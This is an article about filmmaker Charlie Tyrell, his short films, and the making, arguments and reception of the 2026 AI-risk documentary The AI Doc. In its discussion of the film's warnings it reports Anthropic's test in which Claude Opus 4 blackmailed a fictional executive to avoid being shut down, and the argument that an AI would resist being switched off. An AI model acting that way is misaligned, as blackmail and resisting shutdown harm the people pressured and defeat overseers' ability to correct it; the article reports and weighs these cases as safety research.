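# Charlie Tyrell and the documentary "The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist"

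## Tyrell's short films and the making of The AI Doc, 2015 to 2025

Charlie Tyrell is a Canadian filmmaker from Hamilton, Ontario, who became known for short documentaries that mix live action and animation. He and Daniel Roher directed *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 104-minute documentary about the dangers and promise of artificial intelligence. "Apocaloptimist" combines "apocalypse" and "optimist". The film premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2026 and opened in American cinemas that March. It was Tyrell's first feature. Roher had already won an Academy Award for *Navalny*, about the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Of the two directors, Roher is the one who appears on screen, conducting the interviews as an expectant father who wants to know what sort of world his child will live in.

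Work on the film began in 2023, within a year of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced the general public to generative AI (models trained on large collections of existing work to produce text, images, sound or video). The AI labs in the film, the companies that build the most capable models, are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their larger aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some researchers thought this aim posed an existential risk, meaning that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Others warned of more immediate problems. In POV Magazine's *How The AI Doc Brings a Human Touch to an Existential Crisis*, Roher recalled that the first experts the team spoke to told them to expect job losses and political fights over surveillance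 and autonomous weapons within two years.

### The shorts

Tyrell's *I Thought I Told You to Shut Up!!* (2015) is a 13-minute film about Reid Fleming, "the world's toughest milkman", a comic-book character created by David Boswell. Jonathan Demme, who directed *The Silence of the Lambs*, narrated it. The film opened at South by Southwest (SXSW) in Austin, Texas, and won a best documentary award from Canada's National Screen Institute. The institute's profile of Tyrell describes a hybrid style of live action, 2D animation and stop motion. In stop motion, an animator creates the illusion of movement by photographing a real object repeatedly and moving it slightly between shots.

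*My Dead Dad's Porno Tapes* (2018) shows the method most clearly. Tyrell was at film school when his father died in 2008, and he started keeping things that would otherwise have gone to charity or the dump, including tools and clothing. Then his mother found a stack of pornographic VHS tapes, and he stopped her throwing those out too. He said on the podcast *Past Present Feature* that he realised at that moment he had been curating his father, and wondered whether he could tell from the objects who his father was. StationLM's *Facing the Future Without Looking Away* (2026) includes a transcript of the interview.

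Tyrell animated his father's belongings because the family had few home movies, most of them shot by aunts and uncles. He told The Ryersonian, a student newspaper at the Toronto university where he had studied film, that he could really only tell the story with things his father had owned. The objects move in stop motion against a blank white background. The animation took ten days, including three for a single overhead shot of the father's face, ten feet by twenty. Tyrell's mother, brother and sister talk over the pictures in telephone interviews, with subtitles that imitate each speaker's handwriting. The interviews explore why the father was so distant and lead back to how his own parents had treated him.

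David Wain, the comedy director of *Wet Hot American Summer*, narrated *My Dead Dad's Porno Tapes* in the third person. Short of the Week's review credits this narration with keeping Tyrell at the centre of the story without self-indulgence, which Tyrell had worried about. He said on the podcast that Sarah Polley's *Stories We Tell* was the first personal documentary he had seen that did not strike him as overly self-indulgent. He was also prepared to lock his own film away for good if his mother, his siblings or either of his father's brothers objected to it, but none of them did.

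After the film premiered at Sundance in 2018, the New York Times picked it up for its Op-Docs series, SXSW and Hot Docs screened it, and it won two prizes at the Ottawa animation festival. It then made the shortlist for the 2019 Academy Awards, according to Sundance Collab's *Charlie Tyrell*, and won the Canadian Screen Award for best short documentary. Strangers also wrote to Tyrell about their own dead parents.

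*Broken Orchestra* (2019) applies the same habits to other people's story. Philadelphia's public schools had hundreds of broken instruments and no money to mend them. Robert Blackson, of the gallery Temple Contemporary, had the composer David Lang write a piece for the instruments in their broken state. About 400 musicians performed it, and donors then "adopted" instruments to pay for the repairs. Tyrell read about the project and adopted a violin as a present for his sister-in-law, but the concert was over by the time he thought of making a film. In Behind the Lens' *CHARLIE TYRELL finds art and creativity with BROKEN ORCHESTRA*, he said that he likes subjects he can look back on, because a filmmaker who missed the events has to find a less conventional way to tell them. He played the interviews on old television sets around an empty school while a camera glided down the corridors, hoping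 viewers would fill the rooms with memories of their own schooldays. According to RDV Canada's *Broken Orchestra*, the 12-minute film won best short at the Philadelphia Film Festival. It went on to Sundance and SXSW in 2020.

In the same interview, Tyrell gave three conditions for taking on a subject, which AI in 2023 did not obviously meet: he has to feel something about it, see something interesting to do with it, usually visually, and have the impulse.

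### How the feature began

The idea for *The AI Doc* came from Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, and Jonathan Wang, who produced it. That film won seven Oscars in March 2023. In Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, Kwan says the project began the week after the ceremony, when a couple of people from Silicon Valley contacted them to ask what they knew about AI. Kwan later talked to Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, and came away thinking that companies were deploying the technology very fast and that nobody had a plan. He wanted a film that would introduce AI to people who knew nothing about it. He had never directed a documentary, so he turned to the *Navalny* team, whom the producers had met on the awards circuit.

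*“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026) reports that Roher, who had just finished *Navalny*, first refused with an obscenity. The producers told him that the film was too important to turn down. He gave in but wanted a co-director, and suggested Tyrell, a friend from Toronto.

On the podcast behind Info-Tech Research Group's *The Most Insidious AI Narrative*, Tyrell said that in the summer and autumn of 2023 he was "trying to be a little bit dismissive" of what he took for hyperbole about AI. But he and Roher were each expecting a first child (their sons were born a week apart), and talk of a drastically different future was harder to dismiss when his child would have to live in it. Becoming a father also gave him a way into the film, as he has said that he cannot contribute to a topic unless something in his own experience suits it.

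Tyrell and Roher give different accounts of who thought of building the film around fatherhood. Tyrell credits Wang, who pointed out at an early meeting in Kwan's office that both directors were about to become fathers and asked whether they would put themselves in the film. Roher told TheWrap that he had blurted the idea out himself on a Zoom call. They may be remembering different conversations, though Tyrell's account is more detailed and he claims no credit in it. Roher agreed to appear almost at once. Tyrell says he refused as coldly as anyone could refuse people they had just met. He had already made an autobiographical film and did not want to make another, and he thought two fathers with two babies would confuse an audience.

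In *Could AI Make This Documentary?*, Bui gives yet another origin for the film, saying it was conceived when Roher learned that he and his wife, the filmmaker Caroline Lindy, were having a baby. This account is closer to the story on screen than to the order of events. The producer Ted Tremper was already writing to people in the industry three weeks after the Oscars, months before Tyrell joined.

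### Who did what

Tremper, who came from political comedy television, had the job of persuading people to talk. He sent more than 80 emails and got six replies, according to the Associated Press story *Oscar Winners Team In Bid To Make The Definitive AI Documentary* (SHOOTonline, 2026). Those six led to others, and eventually to the heads of the labs, through many off-the-record conversations. Tremper had signed on for five or six weeks but stayed two and a half years.

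The team held about 140 preliminary interviews and filmed more than 40. The transcripts ran to about 3,300 pages, according to the Associated Press and Tremper. Tyrell has said 3,500, but admitted that he could not remember the numbers exactly. Silverstein says that Elon Musk declined to take part, but Roher said in Toronto Life's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human* that Musk agreed and then went silent. Tyrell gives the same account as Roher and adds that the crew was ready to film at a day's notice. The directors' account is probably more reliable because they were there.

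Roher asked the questions. Tyrell's share of the work is harder to identify, partly because the two had no fixed division of labour and partly because the group around them was so large. Roher told TheWrap that at times twelve people were acting as directors, producers and editors at once. Evidently it was Tyrell who told TheWrap that "Daniel" was on the ground being himself, "which he's best at", and that Tyrell could not do that, although the article attributes the remark to Roher.

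The role Tyrell describes is closer to that of a story editor, with his own co-director as a very awkward subject. Roher had handed over notebooks, family footage and recordings of private conversations, and Tyrell could judge more easily than Roher which parts of Roher's life would interest a stranger. He also saw it as his job to make sure that nobody took this access for granted. When Roher recorded a frightened call to his parents in October 2023, Tyrell knew early on that it probably belonged in the film. He kept fairly quiet about it so that the team would not settle on using the scene before Roher had had time to absorb the conversation. His restraint recalls his earlier readiness to shelve his own film for his family's sake. It also fits Wang's description of Roher stopping experts to make them explain themselves while Tyrell watched for places where the story was going soulless.

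For the interviews with the chief executives, Tyrell was not in the room. He followed them, he thinks, on a video feed from Toronto.

### Finding the film in the edit

Tyrell remembers a plan to finish the film in about eight months, before the American election of November 2024. The Associated Press and the editors say the plan was for a year. The film took about two and a half years from the time he joined, and AI kept changing during production.

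Daysha Broadway began editing as soon as the team had the first interview. Davis Coombe, who had edited *The Social Dilemma*, joined later, when the team was stuck, and stayed for about 15 months. In Art of the Cut's *The AI Doc*, Broadway counts about 22 versions of the opening. One was a montage of expectant couples bickering over Zoom, with nothing about AI, meant to make the audience laugh before they heard people predict catastrophe. The editors dropped that version but kept the lighter tone, and they moved the news of the pregnancy later so that it would come as a shock. Another early idea had Roher typing a silly request into an image generator and being astonished at the result. By the time the editors settled the opening, this had become too common to surprise an audience.

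The interviews with the chief executives came so late that the editors had to place them as a block, and they chose to hold them for the end rather than scatter them through the film. This gave what Coombe calls an academic essay something like a plot, with Roher working his way up to the people who ought to have the answers. Lindy, whom Broadway describes as the film's narrator, speaks over parts of it, so this is again a Tyrell film in which someone else narrates a man's life.

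Coombe prefers to leave interviews uncut, but he says the material was so dense that the editors had to "franken-bite" people quite a bit, which means assembling a statement from separate pieces of speech. Many of Roher's reaction shots come from other moments in the same interview. Documentary editors do this all the time, but it means that an expert's quotation from the film may combine remarks made separately.

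### Handmade pictures and machine transcripts

The cinematographer, Lowell A. Meyer, describes the guiding idea in No Film School's *Lowell A. Meyer’s Visual Rebellion* as "a movie AI could not have made". Meyer left lighting stands visible in the frame, moved objects between interviews so that no two setups matched, and mixed digital video with VHS and 8mm film. Tyrell contributed the animation, which grew out of the drawings in Roher's notebooks. He told POV Magazine that he wanted fingerprints on the puppets and small mistakes, partly to oppose the look of the digital world and partly because he thinks people respond to things they can imagine touching.

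Coombe estimates that a day at the animation camera produced less than a second of film. The team rebuilt Roher's studio in Toronto at full size. One recurring character, a computer made from a metal box, has a face of magnetic pieces a centimetre across. For every frame, the animators removed all the pieces and rearranged them, a laborious method for which Tyrell takes responsibility.

Because the work was so expensive, nobody wanted to throw anything away. The crew had built a five-foot mountain of notebooks, artwork and junk, which they first called Bullshit Mountain, for a scene that was later dropped. Coombe reused it as Anxiety Mountain, the climb that leads to the chief executives. A planned sequence on the race between AI companies became a montage of news footage because the film's mood had darkened by that point and the animation money had nearly run out.

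"Handmade" needs some qualification, because one section, about a future utopia, is computer animation. An artist made digital copies of physical props and moved a virtual camera among them. The notes to No Film School's *The AI Doc Breakdown*, a podcast with Tyrell and both editors, list the 3D program Blender among the tools, alongside the stop-motion software Dragonframe. According to the same notes, the team kept AI out of the creative work.

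Any AI-generated image in the film had to carry a label, and Tremper and Tyrell both say the film contains no unlabeled generative AI. Tyrell adds that most of the AI imagery is archive material or comes from news reports. They were less strict about using AI off screen. Tyrell tried generative tools to see what they could do and whether they suggested a story worth following, and Tremper used every tool available while trying to book interviews.

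The team had thousands of pages of transcripts to get through, so it relied on the automatic transcription in Adobe's editing software. When the host of the Info-Tech podcast asked whether the filmmakers had used AI, Tremper gave this as an example of a choice that people in film should discuss openly. Tremper also argued that the discussion has to distinguish generative AI from other machine learning, and a tool from a service.

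## What the film argues and what "apocaloptimist" means

*The AI Doc*, which premiered at Sundance on 27 January 2026, roughly follows the order in which the filmmakers changed their minds. In the Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, Wang says they began by thinking AI was terrible, looked for something good about it and found it, then realised they could not have the good without the bad. Roher goes through the same stages on screen, and he keeps asking people whether they would have a child now, given what they know about AI. In *Movie Review*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many of the people who fear extinction say no, while nearly all the optimists say there has never been a better time.

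### The warnings

The first experts in the film, the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Ilya Sutskever and Shane Legg, describe systems that learn from more data than anyone could read in several lifetimes, according to TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity* (2026). Some interviewees say that engineers grow these systems rather than program them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, explains what this means in a guide for viewers, *The AI Doc Your Questions Answered* (2026). An ordinary programmer writes each instruction and can usually find the faulty one when something breaks. To train a neural network, engineers run an algorithm that repeatedly makes small adjustments to hundreds of billions of numbers until the outputs look right, but they cannot fully explain what the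 model has learned.

The argument for catastrophe builds on this. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says AI could become superhuman "maybe in this decade". Jeffrey Ladish, who studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, explains why a system with a harmless goal could still be a threat. Whatever its goal, it will do better with more power and will fail if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to gather resources and resist control. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the research group EleutherAI, compares people to ants in the path of a new highway, whose builders do not hate the ants but build the road anyway. Yudkowsky says people should not like their odds if they share a planet with much smarter beings that want other things and do not care about them.

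Yudkowsky is the bleakest speaker in the film, though accounts of his advice on having children differ. Liedtke (2026), in *Sam Altman turned down a documentary's requests to talk*, says Yudkowsky advises against bringing any more children into the world. Mowshowitz heard him rule out having children only for himself. Harris says he knows people working on AI risk "who don't expect their child to make it to high school". That line drew audible reactions at a Sundance screening, but it is evidence only of how worried those people are.

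The argument depends on the premise that a very capable AI would want something different from what people want. The film spends little time on this, and Mowshowitz cannot recall hearing the word "alignment", the usual name for the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. MIRI's guide defends the premise with an example. Suppose engineers train an AI to paint a house red, and it does. It may now care about red houses, but it may equally have learned to seek approval, to enjoy moving a brush in regular patterns or to like bright colours. Each motive would produce the same red house, so the engineers would discover the difference only when the AI was in a new setting. The example makes it plausible that they would not know which goal they had instilled, but to show that the goal would be lethal, MIRI also needs the claim that few of the goals an AI might pick up would turn out well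 for people.

The film also mentions an AI that, in Silverstein's summary, learned to blackmail a chief executive because it feared replacement. This matches a test that Anthropic published in June 2025. Researchers invented a company, an executive who planned to shut the AI down, and emails revealing his affair, and they deliberately left the model few ways to prevent the shutdown other than blackmail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the fictional executive in 96% of runs, but the test did not establish that the model was afraid.

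### The search for hope

Roher tells Lindy, who is pregnant, about all this, and she tells him to find some hope. He then openly asks whether there is a way to be optimistic about AI. Mowshowitz admires this candour because the audience can see that Roher now wants to calm down, whatever the truth is.

Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE competitions for inventors, says that children born today are about to enter "a period of glorious transformation". He reasons that technology has done great things for people in the past, so more of it should do more. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, makes a similar case. Under the name Beff Jezos, he leads an online movement called effective accelerationism, whose members want AI to develop as fast as possible. He considers fear of new technology natural and even useful, but thinks people get over it. Other interviewees promise control of the planet's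 climate, and one, according to *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, expects that everyone could have an AI chip in their brain by the 2030s.

Some of the optimists also argue that slowing down would be unethical, because if AI can defeat diseases and hunger, people will die during any delay. One speaker says the real question is whether humanity can survive without AGI, and gives an asteroid strike as an example of a threat it might need AGI to handle.

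The optimists admit that AI will cause problems. According to Reality TV World's *Sundance movie review The AI Doc profoundly human exploration*, they say that every advance has had a downside, that people have kept working on those downsides, and that AI might help with the ones it creates, including environmental harm.

The historical argument has some force, since people have often predicted ruin from a new technology and been wrong. But it depends on AI staying a tool. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, also assumes this when she asks, "what do we want it to do for us?" MIRI objects that a mind more capable than any human may not do what anybody wants. In the film's metaphors, AI may have started out as "a bicycle for the mind", but it is turning into a "self-driving rocket ship".

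The argument from delay has a different gap. The optimists who make it count the people who would die during a delay, but not the chance that hurrying would kill everyone. The argument works if that chance is tiny, so they needed to explain why it is. By Mowshowitz's account, none of them did, although he agrees with the economist Robin Hanson that there are better arguments for low risk than the ones in the film. Harris accepts that the benefits are real but does not think they make anyone safer.

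### Critics of both camps

A third group of interviewees focuses on what AI is already doing. Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, points to data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity and water, some of them in drought-prone parts of the United States. Emily M. Bender, a computational linguist, says the way people talk about AI can "exclude and dehumanize the people it is already impacting". Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, also appears in this part of the film, which covers deepfakes, inequality and job losses. One interviewee says AI workers need no sleep or breaks and "won't join a union".

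They argue, roughly, that the people who predict extinction and the people who predict utopia are both describing machines that do not exist yet, while existing machines harm particular people who have little say in the matter. On this view, governments could address those harms without first settling what a superintelligence would do. This is an objection to the other two camps, rather than one more worry, only if talk of future machines draws attention away from present harms. That may happen in newspapers, but it is less obvious that it happens in lawmaking, since a rule requiring companies to disclose how they test their models would be useful to both Bender and Yudkowsky.

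Deborah Raji, another interviewee, has already won a fight of this kind. Tremper said on Info-Tech Research Group's podcast that she joined a campaign that shamed Amazon into no longer licensing facial recognition to the police, because the software was so bad at identifying people of colour. Amazon still had another surveillance business in Ring, the doorbell camera maker it bought in 2018. Tremper said the cycle began again with that purchase, but he mistakenly placed it after Amazon stopped the police sales in 2020.

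Some of the people Tremper approached went further and told him that AI was all hype, meant to push up share prices. That claim has become harder to defend. ChatGPT struggled with basic arithmetic when it came out in November 2022, and MIRI's guide notes that two and a half years later AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hao's and Bender's complaints do not depend on AI being hype, though, since a more capable AI could use more electricity and replace more workers. Hao is also not against AI as such. Tremper recalled her comparing being "anti-AI" to being against transport, a category far too large to oppose.

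### Why the good and the bad come together

The film's central claim is that the benefits and dangers of AI come from the same capabilities. Its main example is medicine. A model that can predict what a molecule will do in the body can help someone find one that kills a tumour or one that kills people. An AI with enough information about a child to be a good tutor could also use it to spy on and manipulate the child for a company's benefit. Wang told Focus Features that AI may also help people understand what animals are communicating, which could make them care more about other species or help them catch and kill animals more efficiently.

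Harris adds that AI's benefits do not offset its risks, because a large enough disaster would cancel them all. On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, he said that cancer drugs do not prevent bioweapons, but a bioweapons attack could leave a world unable to enjoy the cancer drugs.

Wang concludes that "you can't just filter out the bad and keep the good". This is more convincing for scientific knowledge than for products. A company can help with cancer research and still refuse to answer questions about making a pathogen more contagious. Kwan himself told Focus Features that AI currently makes most sense in "very specific, narrow-use cases". But an attacker needs to get past a company's refusals only once.

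The bioweapons example also covers only part of what the early speakers fear. It involves a person misusing an AI that follows instructions, whereas Yudkowsky and Ladish worry about an AI that doesn't. Making AI perfectly obedient would do nothing to prevent misuse, because it would follow a terrorist's instructions too.

Competition makes both problems worse. Leahy says that several projects racing towards AGI at once is the worst possible situation, and the film includes the argument that the least careful lab will win. Mowshowitz finds this argument weak because it depends on safety making a model less useful and on the competitors being about equally matched. Harris wants a narrow path between two failures. If governments let everyone build and release whatever AI they like, somebody will misuse it. Shutting development down would lose the benefits, and would work only if every country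 joined, including China. Roher therefore goes to the people who run the competing labs.

### The heads of the labs

The film treats five men as running the AI race, and Roher tried to interview all of them. He interviewed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined. Elon Musk of xAI probably didn't decline, although Silverstein reported that he did. Roher says Musk agreed and then went silent, which fits Mowshowitz's summary that he agreed and then got too busy. It also fits Reality TV World's remark that Musk and Zuckerberg were missing "for different reasons".

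Altman was about to become a father himself. Asked whether that scared him, he replied, "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March," but he said he was a little unsettled that children would never be smarter than AI. When Roher asked him to promise that all this would go well, Altman said that was "impossible."

Roher then asked what the heads of the labs were going to do about safety. Altman said that a company builds a new model, tests it carefully, releases it gradually and, if it turns out to be safe, takes the next step. Roher looked confused. Altman conceded that this "doesn't sound as flashy" as one brilliant idea for making AI perfectly safe, but said he believed this was what would happen.

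It is a reasonable way to improve most products, because the early failures are small and the maker learns from them. For AI, it works only if a weaker model's behaviour is a good guide to a stronger one's, and if people can recover from the first serious failure. MIRI disputes the first condition, arguing that researchers cannot reliably test what a model would do at a completely different level of capability. It also quotes OpenAI's own researchers admitting that their methods depend on people supervising the AI, which people will not be able to do reliably once it is much smarter than they are. Roher told Toronto Life that he found Altman's views on how companies were releasing the technology "insufficient".

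Amodei told Roher, "This train isn't going to stop," and said anyone who steps in front of it is "just going to get squished". This is an odd metaphor from someone who runs one of the companies building AI. He reasons that a company that stops alone changes very little because its competitors carry on, so he wants governments to help with coordination and safety. Hassabis goes further and says the coordination has to be international. He also talks at some length about the benefits he hopes for.

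Both men's position assumes that the others would not stop. MIRI's guide argues that an agreement to stop need not depend on trust. Only a few firms make the specialised hardware that advanced AI needs, and a single company, ASML, makes one of the key machines. Inspectors could therefore track the equipment and check that nobody was assembling enough to train a more powerful model. This answers the worry about cheating but does not show that governments would sign. Mowshowitz was disappointed that the film did not spend more time on whether they might.

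Tremper sees one difference between the heads of the labs and the industrialists who hid the dangers of asbestos and leaded petrol. The lab heads say on the record that their product could cause a catastrophe. That makes them more honest, but it didn't reassure Roher.

### The false ending and the real one

After the interviews, the film seems about to end. Roher tries to persuade himself that he can ignore the whole issue, and hopeful pictures of babies fill the screen. In a voice-over late in the film, Lindy says, "The world's always ending, but the world's always beginning too." Earlier, Roher's parents comforted him in much the same way, reminding him that there has always been some threat of apocalypse.

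The film then starts again with what its producers call the fourth act, which disputes the idea that AI will stay on its present course whatever the public or governments decide. Tremper says it highlights times when societies have made rules for dangerous things, and TechRepublic mentions efforts to manage nuclear technology in the mid-twentieth century. These cases show that governments have sometimes controlled a technology they badly wanted. They are less helpful for judging whether rules can keep pace with AI, since a new model can appear within months.

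According to TechRepublic, the film recommends that governments coordinate internationally, AI companies be more open about what they are doing, the law hold those companies accountable, and regulators adapt the rules as the technology changes. Mowshowitz describes the international part as a treaty and adds that the film asks viewers to call their representatives in Congress. A website then directs them to groups they can join. The call for adaptable rules fits a point that the historian Yuval Noah Harari makes in the film. As Tremper reports it, Harari thinks of AI as a relationship that people have to keep working at, not as a problem with one solution.

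MIRI wants a long-term international ban on smarter-than-human AI and believes humanity could not survive the creation of such a system with anything like current knowledge. The film shares Yudkowsky's alarm but keeps to Harris's narrow path, so its proposals stop short of the ban he wants.

The economist Tyler Cowen has objected that the national security establishment will make the final decisions whatever audiences do. Mowshowitz calls this defeatist and replies that officials can take instructions and take part in international agreements. In support of calling Congress, Tremper says an unnamed source asked a lawmaker's staff how many calls it would take to bring an issue to the lawmaker's attention, and was told about ten. Viewers can make those calls, though getting an issue noticed is a long way from getting a treaty.

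### "Apocaloptimist"

Kwan says *The AI Doc*, a title chosen by committee, was deliberately generic, so the team added a more specific subtitle. The "I" in the subtitle is Roher. He told Toronto Life that an apocaloptimist refuses to choose between the view that AI will end the world and the view that it will save it, and he called apocaloptimism "the discipline of acknowledging awe and anxiety simultaneously". Netflix Junkie's *Daniel Roher's "The AI Doc" Comes With a Warning* quotes a definition from both Roher and Tyrell, in which an apocaloptimist considers all the promise and all the peril and then "chooses to coordinate with others to build a future worth living in".

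The film probably did not coin the word, although No Film School's *Daniel Kwan Spent 3 Years Staring into the AI Abyss* says it did. Buddhist Geeks' *Apocoloptimism*, an undated page with a slightly different spelling, says that a friend named Lisa Sherman had introduced its authors to the term several years earlier. They use it for people who stay optimistic about life while old ways of doing things collapse, and they take "apocalypse" in its Greek sense of an unveiling. The climate movement has a similar term, "apocalyptic optimism", which the newsletter article *These Apocalyptic Optimists Are Building a Better World Today* credits to the sociologist Dana Fisher. Fisher's optimists accept that severe crises are certain and fight for the best outcome anyway, whereas in the film catastrophe is only a possibility.

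The film's ending does not support reading "apocaloptimist" as a forecast that AI will frighten everyone and then turn out well. Altman has refused to promise a good outcome, nobody in the closing part gives odds, and Kwan hopes audiences will leave certain only that "the default path we're on is not the one we want".

Roher defines apocaloptimism as an attitude of living with hope and fear together, which suits the babies and Lindy's voice-over very well. The false ending works because the film continues past it, which suggests that the right attitude is not enough. Mowshowitz similarly thinks the title describes an account of how Roher became an apocaloptimist and why he wanted to be one, without any argument that apocaloptimism is correct.

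The directors' joint definition fits the last act best because it makes hope depend on what people do. Harris makes a similar point in an Associated Press story carried by Newsday, saying that humanity has a shot at avoiding a dystopia only if there is "collective clarity" that it is heading for one. On this reading, an apocaloptimist believes that AI can go well if enough people act and will probably go badly if they do not.

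The film makes a much better case for the second half of that belief than for the first. Its interviewees explain at length why the present race is dangerous. Treaties, liability and openness might slow the race and make companies more careful, but none of them would solve the technical problem of giving a superhuman AI the right goals. MIRI says the same of its own proposed ban, which it recommends as a way to gain time to work out how humanity could survive.

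## Reception in 2026 and comparison with other AI documentaries

At the Sundance premiere of *The AI Doc*, the audience half laughed and half gasped when Altman said he wasn't scared of becoming a father, according to Silverstein. The film went to South by Southwest in March, where Tyrell took questions with Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology. Focus Features released it in American cinemas on 27 March. It grossed about $1.3 million, which is very little for a wide release. It was available to stream at home from 14 April and was on Netflix by 15 September.

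Netflix suits Kwan's original aim better than cinemas did, because people who know nothing about AI are unlikely to buy a ticket to a documentary about it. The Center for Humane Technology says in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people can now see the film, though this figure counts potential viewers, not actual ones. Roher was still promoting the film on 8 October, when he appeared on Democracy Now! with Harris. He said he was "really scared" and struggling to compartmentalise what he had learned.

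On 21 October, the film's Rotten Tomatoes score was 86% from 57 reviews, down from 89% from 53 reviews earlier in the year. Metacritic gave it 65 out of 100 in April, based on ten reviews. The scores differ so much because Rotten Tomatoes reports the percentage of critics who liked a film, however mildly, while Metacritic averages their grades. Those grades ranged from 30 in Screen Daily to 100 in The Playlist, with 60 in the New York Times and 90 in Variety. Metacritic also lists one nomination at SXSW and one at the Golden Trailer Awards, which are for film advertising.

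### Balance and fact-checking

TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) has the clearest version of the complaint that the film presents both sides and judges neither. The heads of the labs have an enormous financial interest in getting everyone to use AI, and the reviewer objects that Roher gives their reassurances as much credence as other people's warnings. The review is unfair to the executives in one respect, because it says they all told Roher that everything will be great. Altman refused to promise that, and Amodei, according to Mowshowitz, only told Roher to do what he would have done anyway. But the executives do have a conflict of interest, and newcomers to the subject need to hear about it.

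Communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt attacks the film's balance from the other direction in Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, arguing that it gives people who predict extinction an authority they have not earned. Weiss-Blatt thinks the film should have told viewers that Yudkowsky has said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that Leahy has argued for a 20-year pause in development. It should have, but the fact that these proposals are drastic is not evidence that the danger is imaginary.

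Weiss-Blatt also disputes three statements that Roher lets pass. When Roher asks whether anybody taught Anthropic's model to blackmail people, Ladish answers that "it learned to do that on its own." The answer is right in that Anthropic had not set out to teach blackmail, but it makes the result sound spontaneous, when the researchers went through hundreds of prompts to get it.

Leahy says selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt replies that consumer protection, employment, privacy and other laws already cover AI. Most of those laws also cover sandwich shops, so the reply doesn't settle which is more regulated, but it does show that AI companies are subject to existing laws.

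Weiss-Blatt's best correction is to Hao's warning in the film that people could run out of drinking water because of data centres. Hao had to correct a figure for water use in *Empire of AI* that was off by a factor of 4,500. Weiss-Blatt adds that data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, used about 905 million gallons in a year, while the county's golf courses used 29 billion. Viewers would have been better off with these numbers, although a county total can hide a shortage in one town.

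Mowshowitz defends Roher's habit of agreeing with whoever he is talking to, because Roher is open about it. He also thinks that letting the optimists make their pitch uninterrupted shows outsiders how little argument it contains. That may work for people who already follow the debate, but a newcomer can't tell whether the optimists had no argument or the editors cut it. Roher's openness about being swayed is also no substitute for checking facts.

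### Questions for the lab heads

Pulliam-Moore (2026) argues in a review for The Verge, *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists alike*, that the filmmakers secured excellent access but barely used it, and that Roher asks Altman and Amodei "softball questions" about their feelings on the future. Film Festival Today's *SXSW Review* (2026) criticizes the film because nobody asked the executives why the world needed this technology at all. Screen Daily's *The AI Doc Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) contrasts the interviews with *Navalny*, in which Roher sometimes asked tough questions, but it also describes Altman as sharper and more nuanced than the film's other advocates of AI.

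Mowshowitz agrees that Roher did not grill the chief executives. He thinks this was the right choice, because Roher lacks the technical knowledge to ask the hard questions Mowshowitz would want and did better to keep them talking as earnestly as possible.

But some hard questions need no technical knowledge. A layman could have asked Amodei why he was helping to drive a train he said nobody could stop. Altman said OpenAI could use its lead over its competitors to make AI safe. Mowshowitz himself doubts that OpenAI had a lead over Anthropic even then, and a reporter could have checked whether it did. Roher has since criticized Altman more sharply, telling Toronto Life that he is "extraordinarily good at acting human".

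### Keeping up with the news

TheWrap complained at Sundance that the film was already out of date because it left out the sexual images of real people that Musk's chatbot Grok was producing without their consent, and a United Nations announcement about water from the week before. No documentary could have covered an announcement that recent. Pulliam-Moore argues more convincingly that Roher's questions to Altman and Amodei would seem shallow to anyone who had followed the news. By March, Altman was being criticized over a deal with the Department of Defense, and Amodei was fighting the Pentagon over Anthropic's refusal to give it unchecked access to the company's models.

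Tyrell responded to this criticism in an interview with Bui around the time of the SXSW screening. He said one of the biggest challenges was finding "the evergreen version of the story", one that would outlast the news. He said the film would have looked very different a year earlier and would look different again a year later. He was glad to release it then because the news about Anthropic made some of what people say in it very apt.

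He was presumably talking about the same Pentagon dispute that Pulliam-Moore uses against the film. Both have a point, since the interviews had aged but the argument that companies and governments are racing each other for control of AI had not. The editors had also spent years trying to keep the film from becoming dated, which left it less detailed. Nonfics, in a favorable review, warns that the film will teach little to anyone already interested in AI.

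### The father on screen

Screen Daily argues that Roher's attempts to make the story personal get in the way of rigorous investigation. TheWrap objects that the constant cuts to his face and the emotional voice-overs make a film about a subject that affects everybody seem to be about one man's anxieties. Tyrell had the same worry when he made the short about his father.

Nonfics agrees that most first-person films about public issues are self-centred, but replies that Roher asks what almost anyone would ask and that his reactions help the audience identify with him. Mowshowitz thinks the film works because it is "centrally real". That needs some qualification because, although Roher's fear was real, the editors partly determined when it appears on screen.

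The fatherhood story also affects what the film leaves out. A father who asks whether his son will be all right mostly gets forecasts in reply. He is less likely to ask who will own the technology, or what happens to children whose parents can't pay for it. Brian Tallerico, reviewing the film for RogerEbert.com, says its biggest problem is that it lets people promise digital tutors and doctors for everyone without asking enough about class and wealth. Some of the interviewees compare AI to fire, but Tallerico points out that the richest 1% never controlled fire.

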